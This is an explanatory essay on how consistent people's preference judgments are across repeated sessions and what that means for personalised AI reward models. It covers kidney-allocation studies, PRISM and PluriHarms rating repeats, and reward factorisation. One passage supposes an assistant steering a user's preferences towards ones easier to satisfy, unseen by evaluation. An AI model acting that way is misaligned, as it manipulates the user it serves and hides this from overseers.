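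The easy pairs don't distinguish individuals, because everyone gives the same answer. On the contested pairs, people agreed with themselves 23 to 30 percentage points more often than with one another. Correcting self-agreement for agreement between strangers, as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, gives 0.56 to 0.61, which is also the reliability of a single answer to one of these pairs. That is high for one question, but the researchers designed these pairs to divide people, and half of the repetitions came from the same session as another repetition.

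Participants differed greatly in consistency. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 participants always chose the same patient, while three or four split their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

### Why close calls change

Accidental clicks probably account for few of the changes. After each choice in Study Two, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of trials.

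On the contested pairs, participants took 9 to 10 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 11 to 14 seconds when they gave the opposite answer, so haste is not a good explanation either. The number of features on which the patients differed also seems to matter little, since people gave the same answer 99% of the time on the first easy pair, where the patients differed on all five.

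The best explanation in the data is that people change their answers when the two patients seem about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each participant's choices and used them to estimate the difference in value between the patients in each pair. Participants with a larger estimated difference on a contested pair answered it more consistently (rank correlation 0.54). This result is partly circular because the fit included the repeated pairs, so switching often between two patients itself reduced the estimated difference between them.

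Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can switch between them while following a consistent strategy. A system trained on a single answer would treat that answer as a real preference, even though the outcome matters to both patients. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) therefore studies indecision in choices between kidney patients, where earlier research had assumed strict preferences.

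Contested pairs are the most informative, so a developer can't leave them out, but can ask people about each pair several times, on different days, to find out which answers are dependable. Boerstler and colleagues recommend this for grave decisions, but accept that one session may be enough where people's preferences are clear or little is at stake.

### Do people change how they decide?

The six repeated pairs made up only a small part of each session. To use the other answers too, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and applied it to every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in Study Two). They counted how often the models from two of a person's sessions predicted the same choice. They ran this analysis with logistic regression and again with random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture thresholds and interactions between features.

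For comparison, the researchers invented a decision-maker that always follows the same rule. In Study Two, it gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. If the patients are tied, it considers elderly dependents, then years of life gained, then obesity and finally working hours. The researchers applied this rule to the scenarios each participant had seen and fitted models to the resulting choices in the same way.

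| Average agreement between models | One person, two sessions | Two different people | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, random forest | 80.9% | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Study One, logistic regression | 84.8% | 79.9% | 90.3% |
| Study Two, random forest | 79.6% | 73.4% | 88.6% |
| Study Two, logistic regression | 82.7% | 77.7% | 89.3% |

The rule-follower's models give different predictions for about one pair in ten, even though its rule never changes, because 60 choices are too few to identify the rule exactly. The predictions of real participants' models agreed significantly less often, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change their decision model from session to session.

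However, the rule-follower also never makes a random choice. A person with fixed weights would choose differently on close pairs from one session to the next, and these random differences would make the fitted models disagree more. Ana, the invented chatbot user whose weights never change, shows how large the effect can be. If two profiles are both weighted sums, they agree on a share of random pairs equal to

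1 − θ/180°

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as directions in space. The squares of Ana's eight weights add up to 2. After 60 comparisons, the squared standard error of each weight is 0.092. Errors that merely stretch or shrink the whole list do not affect her choices, which leaves seven directions in which errors matter, with a total of 7 × 0.092 = 0.64. For two profiles from separate sets of 60 comparisons, cos θ is then about 2/2.64 = 0.76, which makes θ about 41°. The profiles would agree on only 77% of pairs.

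The kidney participants were much more predictable than Ana. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitting one fixed logistic model to each person. These models predicted 90% of held-out choices in Study One and 89% in Study Two, whereas even a perfect profile could predict only about 72% of Ana's. But the session models had more unknowns to estimate, because their inputs included each patient's features as well as the differences between patients. This let them weigh a feature differently for the left and right patients. In Study Two, each session model had 11 unknowns to estimate from 60 choices.

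We can repeat the calculation for a person with fixed weights whose choices are 89% predictable. The differences in value would have a standard deviation of about 4.7, compared with 1.4 for Ana, and each comparison would carry about 0.08 units of information. The errors in the ten directions that matter add up to about 2.1, so cos θ is 22/(22 + 2.1) = 0.91 and the models agree on about 87% of pairs. If the error variance is 42% larger than the usual formula gives, as in Sur and Candès's simulation with five observations per unknown, agreement falls to 84%. The observed agreement for logistic regression was 83%, so random choices alone could account for nearly all the disagreement.

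The opposite assumption fits the result about as well. Suppose people chose without randomness, and changes in their weights between sessions caused all of the 11% of choices that a fixed model failed to predict. The same formula, with the rule-follower's fitting errors added, would then give agreement of about 82%. These calculations are rough because they assume that values are weighted sums with normally distributed differences, and they do not apply to random forests. But they show that agreement between session models is a poor way to distinguish changing preferences from random choices.

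Decision rules that are not weighted sums could also make the models disagree. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people explained their reasoning about difficult kidney allocation choices. According to Cousins and colleagues' summary, some people considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, and others counted the features in each patient's favour. If a weighted sum is fitted to such choices, its weights depend on which pairs the person was shown. This is probably a minor problem on average, though, because a model that allowed for such rules was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression.

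Cousins and colleagues also simulated a decision-maker with a fixed rule and random errors. It gave a patient one point each for gaining more years of life, having dependents and waiting more than six years, then added normally distributed noise to the difference in points. After training on 700 of its choices, their model predicted only 76% of the rest, although the rule never changed. A simulated decision-maker with fixed preferences and as much noise as the real participants would have been a better baseline than the rule-follower.

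Participants in Study Two saw each repeated pair twice in every session, which allows a more direct test of whether their weights varied from day to day. If the weights did vary, two answers from the same session should agree more often than two answers from different sessions, as they did in the Swiss water survey. The published modal shares combine all the repetitions, so they can't show whether this happened.

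### Do people agree with themselves more than with others?

According to the random forest analysis, people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with other participants. Boerstler and colleagues call this small difference surprising. It would be worrying for pluralistic alignment, because individual profiles would capture little that distinguishes one person from another.

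But the two figures are not comparable. The comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 choices, while the comparison of each person with themselves used models fitted to single sessions of 60. A model fitted to more data contains less error, which brings two people's models closer together if the people really are similar. The difference in data therefore favored agreement between people over self-agreement.

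The angle formula gives a rough correction. For logistic regression in Study Two, 82.7% agreement within a person corresponds to a cosine of 0.86, and 77.7% agreement between people to 0.76. Combining ten sessions removes about nine tenths of the error variance, whether it comes from random choices or passing moods. If the models of different people had also used one session each, they would have agreed on about 73% of pairs instead of 78%, and the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others would have been ten points instead of five.

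A fairer comparison would split each person's ten sessions into two halves and fit a model to each half. If differences between sessions are independent and average out, the two models of one person should agree on about 92% of pairs, and models of two different people on about 77%. The raw answers to the six repeated pairs in Study Two show a similar gap. On average, people agreed with themselves 90% of the time and with another participant 77% of the time.

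These figures are fairly encouraging for individual profiles, but each half would contain about 300 comparisons spread over five days. Sixty comparisons in one sitting gave much less distinctive profiles, even for attentive people whose choices were 89% predictable.

### A larger study with three to five sessions

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people. Participants again made 60 choices per session, this time between patients described by eight features, and saw six repeated pairs twice in each session. The analysis includes the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Of these, 132 completed all five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and all five took a little over eight days.

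On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient and the eighth favoured the other. These figures may slightly understate how much people wavered, because most participants saw each pair only six to ten times, and having so few repetitions biases the estimated share of usual answers upwards.

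This study also avoided the circularity in the earlier test of close calls. Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights from the pairs that were not repeated, then used them to calculate how close each repeated pair was for that person. People still changed their answers more often on close pairs. They also changed them more often if they took longer to decide or if their fitted model spread its weight over many features. The link with spread-out weights may be partly an artefact, since noisy answers can look like a balanced set of values.

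Models fitted to two of a person's sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Steady drift in people's weights should have made models from sessions eight days apart differ noticeably more than models from sessions two days apart. The weak correlation is more consistent with randomness in people's choices, or with day-to-day changes in mood that don't accumulate. Some drift is still possible, because errors in the session models would also weaken the correlation.

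### How much harder unstable people are to predict

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures, how consistently they answered repeated pairs and how closely their session models agreed. This gave 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 who were unstable on both, and two mixed groups of 49 and 55 who were stable on only one.

They then trained a neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Some of this gap follows from how the researchers formed the groups, since people who give different answers to the same question must be harder to predict. The network may have predicted their answers nearly as well as their inconsistency allowed.

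The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on half of everyone's answers combined. The gap between steady and unsteady people was then only 5 percentage points, but errors were higher for every group than with individual networks. The gap shrank because the pooled model predicted steady people less accurately.

Another test shows more clearly how much of the problem was lasting change. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on all the later ones. Random choices should cause errors immediately, while a lasting change in a person's weights should cause more errors over time. For networks trained on the first session, the least stable group's fitted error rate started about ten percentage points above the most stable group's and rose by no more than about four points over the next four sessions, so most of the extra error was present from the start.

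### Proposed mechanisms of change

Keswani and colleagues suggest that groups change in different ways. People who gave consistent answers to the repeated pairs came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. This could be fatigue, because considering one feature is easier than weighing eight, or they may have started out unsure and gradually worked out their real priorities. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

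A second group of 55 people gave unsteady answers but had fairly steady session models, and they used many features throughout. Their values may not have changed, since stable weights can still produce unsteady answers when many pairs are close calls.

The third mechanism, large changes in the importance of different features, is meant to explain the people who were unstable on both measures. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the measure of change adds up squared differences between consecutive sessions' models and so can only increase. Its strong correlation with session number, 0.74, would appear even if all the differences were estimation errors. These errors are also larger for people who choose more randomly. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that random responses could explain this group's behaviour, and its members answered faster than those of the second group.

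Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted weights among the people who answered most consistently, though the differences between groups were only marginally significant. These people relied on few features but said that more had influenced them. A retest would give them similar profiles, but some of these people might not recognise their own values in those profiles.

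### Do changed judgments last?

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people, nearly all from the UK, judge six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should sacrifice the one, and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other.

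After another week, 241 of them gave a third rating, which helps to tell lasting changes from chance. The odds of reversing a judgment between the second and third ratings were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it between the first two as for those who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that changes generally did not persist, and that people had mostly not changed their minds for a reason. Self-reports support this. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing a dilemma had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

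But some changes may have lasted. Only about 12% of judgments reversed between the second and third occasions, so odds five times as high imply that roughly a third of the people who had reversed a judgment reversed it again. If every change were due to chance, that share should be slightly under half, allowing for people who moved to the middle of the scale. The estimate is approximate, but it is consistent with a minority of the changes being real.

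### Which of a person's preferences to follow

Combining answers from two days makes sense if they differ only by chance, but not if the person's preferences have changed. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination of them or neither.

Keswani and colleagues argue that how a system should handle changing or inconsistent choices depends on the cause. If people simplified their choices because they were tired, the system should follow the earlier sessions, when they considered everything. If they were working out what they valued, the later sessions are better evidence. People who remain inconsistent may not have formed a preference yet, in which case the system should keep asking. Or they may be judging each case carefully, in which case the system could follow their current preferences while pointing out where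 their answers conflict. Existing training methods can give recent choices more weight or discount random errors, but a developer has to know which problem each user has. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't provide this information, and that systems should also ask people for their reasons.

One proposal is to follow the preferences a person would have if fully informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers this a partial solution. The proposal works if people have fixed underlying preferences and are only discovering them, because then there is one correct target. It does not settle what to do when a person's informed preferences change, whether by choice or by gradual drift.

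The problem becomes harder if the system can cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses Alice, who at first wants her assistant to help her eat healthily and later wants something else. Respecting her present wishes seems right if she changed her mind freely. But an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have steered her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy, which might have horrified the earlier Alice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences would receive a perfect score even if it had steered her in this way. A retest would not detect the steering either, because once Alice's preferences had settled, her answers could be perfectly consistent.

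Nobody in the kidney studies received advice from an AI system between sessions, so this kind of influence can't explain the changes. Most of the changes were on close calls, and there is little sign that people adopted new values within two weeks. Combining the sessions is a reasonable default for such short intervals. Where two profiles of the same person still lead to different decisions, a developer could show the person those cases and let them choose between the profiles, as the food-rescue researchers did with their two kinds of model.

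## People who judged the same chatbot answers twice

The kidney researchers planned their repeats. People who build AI preference datasets seldom do, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for items that the same person had happened to judge more than once. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

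Both datasets contain ratings, not comparisons, so a generous mood can change a person's scores without changing which answers they prefer.

### Searching for accidental repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, but lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms because no annotator there had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. 136 of the 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

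Fairly small errors can produce a rate close to 20%. Suppose a person's rating of the same answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is not much on a slider without numbers. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and nearly one pair in five will differ by at least 15 points.

### Why the typical annotator's rate looks so high

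Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine among typical annotators. The figure is surprisingly high, given that only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. The paper's appendix suggests that the two figures describe different sets of pairs. This is a simpler explanation than a few very consistent people contributing most of the pairs, which could also put the median above the overall rate.

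The appendix repeats the search with several similarity thresholds. At the same threshold of 0.9, it finds 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The median of 56% fits this larger set. An earlier draft of the paper reported that only 27% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that figure is right, the median annotator's rate in the smaller set would be zero, so the 56% can't come from that set.

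The larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM participants saw up to four answers, each from a different model, to the first message of a conversation. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, so the 8,011 conversations produce up to about 48,000 such pairs from their opening messages alone. People should rate a good answer and a bad one differently, so a 15-point gap between them is not a sign of instability.

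The paper's average gap for PRISM, 23.7 points, also seems to come from the larger set. Only 20% of the near-duplicate pairs differed by 15 points or more, so for near-duplicates to average 23.7, those pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, even if every other pair differed by just under 15. Of the three figures, therefore, only the 20% describes near-duplicates.

### Forty-four identical exchanges

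Not all of the 136 inconsistent pairs are true repeats. The prompt was identical in 135, but the answer was also identical in only 65. In 44 of these 65, both copies of the answer came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues examined these 44 pairs one by one and found that the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

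The researchers sorted the pairs by likely cause, based on the topic of the exchange, whether the answer was clearly good or bad, how far apart the scores were, whether several standards could apply, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Content of the exchange | Pairs | No real preference | Preference constructed on the spot | Error in using the task | Real but unsettled preference |
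|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The 25 cases in the first category are non-attitudes. In one, the same person gave ratings of 89 and 15 to a correct explanation of whether one may bury a geocache. In a case of constructed preference, a person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The errors include an answer that only repeated the question, which one person rated 47 and 1.

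The 57% in the table is a share of unstable ratings only, because the researchers picked these 44 pairs for having scores at least 15 points apart. They acknowledge that it doesn't show how many ratings overall reflect no preference. They also do not report how many identical exchanges received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often people changed their ratings. The results in an appendix to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* are a little more encouraging, since scores for duplicates were closer when one participant gave both than when two participants did.

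The link between content and cause results partly from the method. The researchers inferred that a person had no preference largely because the exchange gave no reason to have one, so they were bound to put greetings in that category. The four exchanges about ethics or politics matter much more for value profiles than the 18 pleasantries, but four cases are too few to support any conclusion.

In some of the 44 pairs, the participant may have rated both copies of an answer at the same time. After the first message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, generated with some randomness. A short reply to a thank-you will often be identical both times, and a participant who saw two copies had little reason to rate both carefully. In four of the nine examples the paper prints, one of the scores is exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, these participants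 may have left it there. Even repeats from separate conversations were probably close together in time, since the whole study took 70 minutes on average.

### Two wordings of one harmful request

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be worse than the other. In one of these, the first prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asked for a more graphic version that included the cat's injuries. Across the four pairs, annotators rated the worse request more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. The count of 240 inconsistencies includes all 106, even though it is sensible to rate a worse request higher.

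The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two requests in each pair equivalent. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. These larger gaps occurred only 5% of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 22% for two questions about how security researchers take an app apart and 24% for two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

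Annotators may not have seen the two reactor prompts as equivalent. The first asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was 80 for the first and 65 for the second, so the wording affected the group as a whole. The two security questions had almost the same average ratings, 48 and 49, so the large gaps went in both directions.

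No annotator rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell how many of these gaps are due to wording. Some people would have given different scores even if the prompt had stayed the same. To separate the two causes, researchers could show half the annotators the original wording again and the other half the new wording. If the second group's scores changed more, the difference would be an effect of the wording.

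### Could a better noise model handle this?

One objection is that statistical models can already handle noisy answers. A model can give each annotator a personal level of noise, allow some items to be noisier than others, and average out the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view and accept that such models are available.

Their main reply is that inconsistent judgments need different remedies depending on the cause. The developer should drop a judgment that has no preference behind it. A judgment that depends on the wording is still informative, but only about that wording. If people misread the task, the developer should fix the task. A model that treats all three as different amounts of noise doesn't distinguish between them.

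The security questions suggest that a simple noise model would fit badly. On these questions, 22% of pairs differed by more than 30 points. If everyone's ratings had the same normally distributed error, only about 46% of pairs would then have been within 15 points, but 63% were. Most people were fairly consistent, and a minority gave very different scores. However, a model that allows for occasional slips or for a less consistent group could reproduce this pattern, which is the point of the objection.

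Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They argue that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to such a bias because those models treat errors as cancelling out.

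This second argument is weaker because its measure of inconsistency uses ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same one. It divides the variance of one annotator's ratings on a single theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random groups of that annotator's ratings. Someone who rates a trivial privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 therefore looks less consistent than someone who condemns every request on the theme. The 13-point difference may partly reflect whether people judge case by case or by topic.

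Random errors can also create a bias on a scale with fixed ends. Suppose a careful annotator would rate a dangerous request 90, and a careless one agrees but clicks at random one time in five. Random clicks average about 50, so the careless annotator's average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, which looks more lenient even though the two share the same values. A noise model that includes random clicks would correct for this.

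The first argument matters more for value profiles. A small weight on caution can come from indifference, carelessness or a different reading of the word, and no noise model can tell these apart when each item is answered only once. The proposed categories don't solve the problem either, because a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce identical ratings, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. They also leave open whether removing or down-weighting suspect answers would improve a reward model.

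### A planned retest after three days

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more direct evidence, because its ten participants made comparisons and the researchers planned the repeats. The table adds rough 95% intervals to the agreement rates, calculated as if all comparisons were independent.

| Strength of the first preference | Same answer preferred again | Agreement | 95% interval |
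|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 77% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 61% to 87% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 79% |

The data are consistent with people repeating their slight preferences only as often as chance would predict, but also with people repeating them as often as their strong ones. Agreement differed by 15 percentage points between slight and strong preferences, with an interval from −7 to 37. The researchers would have needed about 150 comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

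Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. If individual agreement rates vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, the interval for overall agreement widens to about 55% to 81%. That range runs from barely above chance to the consistency of the German respondents who chose between health states.

Corrected for a chance rate of 50%, the observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.36, close to the 0.38 in the Swiss water survey. But the chatbot users judged the answers again after only three days, compared with six months in the Swiss survey. Their pairs should also have been relatively easy to judge, because the researchers generated pairs of answers to 100 past questions for each participant and kept the 15 pairs that differed most in substance. Ordinary chatbot answers are often more alike, so people would probably repeat fewer of their choices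 between them.

### What happens when developers drop slight preferences

The researchers excluded ties when they built and tested their reward model, and also excluded slight preferences because they were less consistent. Of the 821 judgments that passed their quality checks, 148 were ties and 382 were slight preferences, which left 291 (35%).

The exclusion makes users look more consistent than they are. Slight preferences made up 39% of the retest but 57% of all the preferences in the dataset. If we weight the agreement rates for slight and clearer preferences by how common each type is in the dataset, overall agreement falls from 68% to about 65%. The paper compares its model's accuracy with the 73.9% agreement rate, which covers only the clearest third of the judgments. The accuracy ceiling is lower for the rest, and the model's performance on them is unknown.

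This matters more for a personal profile than for a shared model, because researchers can make up for the loss in a shared model by recruiting more people. If one user's answers to 30 comparisons split in the same proportions, only about 11 will be strong preferences. In the earlier calculation for Ana, cutting 30 random comparisons to 11 would reduce the reliability of a weight from 0.58 to 0.33. The real loss would be smaller because strong preferences are more dependable than average, but close calls also contain information about how a person trades one quality against another.

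Keeping only strong preferences also distorts the fitted weights. It removes the pairs on which the user hesitated, so the model overestimates how predictable the user's choices are. It would then be overconfident about close pairs, which are common in normal use. It is better to keep the slight preferences but give them less weight in the fit. The model could also treat "much better" and "slightly better" as separate answers, which would use the user's report of how strong each preference was.

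### How rare repeated judgments are

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because, in more widely used datasets, people rarely rate the same output twice, few items are reworded, and there are few records of when each judgment was made. They don't say how many datasets have these problems. Many datasets also don't record who gave each rating, which makes it impossible to find repeat ratings by the same person. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to fill this gap.

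A few smaller studies include some form of repeated judgment. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Each person talked to four models at once, then rated the four conversations from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The highest-rated conversation also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which means that people's ratings and rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

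Participants had no time to change their values between the rating and the ranking, so the disagreement shows how much a profile can depend on how preferences are collected. Behaviour matched a person's stated favourite even less often, with measures such as which model a participant wrote to first agreeing in only 30% to 39% of cases. A developer who infers preferences from such behaviour might get a very different profile from one who asks for ratings.

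Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to score how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. They repeated some pairs after a delay, with the answers in reverse order. In three sets of 24 repeats, annotators gave the same score 16, 18 and 19 times, or 74% overall. They changed about a quarter of their scores even though personal values should hardly matter when judging similarity.

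Repeats would add little work to a large annotation project. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to measure that person's consistency. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences between annotators in the study's measure of inconsistency, so these traits can't replace repeats.

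These recommendations don't suit a user who answers only 30 comparisons. At a rate of 5% to 8%, that user would see about two repeats, and reaching 15 repeats would take roughly 190 to 300 comparisons. Even with 20 repeats, the 95% interval for a user whose true agreement rate is 70% would extend about 20 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a careful user from a careless one. But with two repeats from each of 300 users, a developer could estimate average agreement to within about four points. That would show how far to trust profiles in general, though it would still be difficult to identify the users whose profiles are unreliable.

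### Reliable averages from inconsistent people

Reported reliability is much higher for some AI datasets than for any of these retests. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. In 258 conversations, they placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared the versions in pairs on overall preference and other questions. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties to turn these judgments into a score for each position.

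Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the four scores separately in each half. Reliability was 0.975 with a label marking the advertisement as sponsored and 0.966 without one. This shows that the crowd's average preferences would be much the same with different conversations. The data can't show whether any individual annotator was consistent, because there is only one answer per question for each pair of versions. Ai and colleagues also warn that the figures do not set a ceiling on human performance.

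Averages can be this reliable even if single answers are nearly random. Each half of the data contains 774 answers to the question about overall preference. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of about 0.97 for 774 answers corresponds to only 0.04 for a single answer. The calculation is approximate, and high reliability is easier to reach when there are only four positions to score and one is clearly unpopular.

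Developers can't decide whether to personalise from pooled reliability alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose annotators prefer the advertisement at the end rather than the beginning in 60% of comparisons. Each half of the data has 129 comparisons of these two positions, enough to identify the more popular one about 99% of the time. The pooled scores would be the same whether 60% of people always want it at the end and 40% always want it at the beginning, or each person picks the end at random with 60% probability. In the first case, two answers from the same person would always agree, and a personal profile would be very useful. In the second, they would agree 52% of the time, and a profile would be useless.

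Simulated users show a similar gap between averages and individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's background and written values and had it rank the same four models in that person's place. The pooled scores from these simulations correlated with the human scores at 0.98 or 0.99, though over only four models. But the simulated user picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time when it held its own conversations, and 40% when it read the participant's. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings matched 68.8% of the time.

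Individual raters can be reliable too, at least on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 chatbot answers, and the scores of any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average. The nine-person average had a reliability of 0.996, which implies about 0.965 for a single rater by the Spearman-Brown formula. The raters must have been very consistent, because random errors would have lowered their agreement. But this agreement leaves at most about 3% of the variation in scores for personal taste and error combined, so a value profile would have almost nothing to capture.

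## Reward models fitted to a new user from a few comparisons

Several research groups now fit personalised reward models to a new user from three to thirty comparisons, far fewer than the 200 Ana needed for reliable weights. They first use other people's choices to learn how tastes usually vary, then estimate only where the new user falls within that variation.

### Reward factorization step by step

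Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a method called PReF. It assumes that each user's reward function, which scores answers, is a weighted sum of a few base reward functions that all users share:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, the φ's are the base functions and the λ's are user i's weights. As in Ana's model, choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve, but a neural network learns the φ's from the choices of many users, rather than someone deciding in advance that one φ should stand for brevity and another for warmth.

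To train it, the researchers arrange those choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They use singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table with a few underlying patterns, to get a rough first estimate of the base functions and everyone's weights. They then adjust both to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. When they skipped the decomposition, the results varied much more between training runs.

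The method needs many users to judge the same pairs, but most datasets of human choices, including PRISM, lack this overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o role-play the PRISM participants and make the missing choices.

For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the weights λ are unknown, so the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. After each comparison, PReF searches for a pair of responses that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The system then favours responses that score highly under the fitted weights.

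### Fewer unknowns need fewer comparisons

A base function may depend on hundreds of features of an answer, but the new user's comparisons only have to determine J weights. The earlier calculation for Ana shows how much this helps. Suppose her choices stay as predictable as before, but her tastes vary along K equally important dimensions instead of eight. The variance of 2 in her differences in value is then divided among K weights, while each comparison still carries 0.18 units of information about each one. The reliability after n random comparisons is

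(2/K) / (2/K + 1/(0.18n)) ≈ n / (n + 2.75K)

| Shared dimensions | Reliability after 15 comparisons | After 30 | Comparisons needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 74 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 149 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 198 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 495 |

The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues used six base functions for PRISM and eight for their other dataset, so PReF has about as many unknowns as Ana's original profile. Even if PReF's choice of pairs makes 15 comparisons as informative as 40, the reliability with eight dimensions is only about 0.65.

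A version with three dimensions shows what happens to an individual. Suppose that, among earlier users, people who like brief answers also tend to like frank ones and dislike caution, and that similar patterns connect the other five qualities. The developer finds three base functions:

- plainness = (brevity + frankness − caution) / √3
- friendliness = (warmth + humour − formality) / √3
- scholarship = (worked examples + cited sources) / √2

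Ana's eight true weights correspond to 1.15 on plainness, 0.75 on friendliness and 0.07 on scholarship. If answer A is one unit plainer than B but one unit less friendly, she values A 0.40 more than B and has a 60% chance of choosing it.

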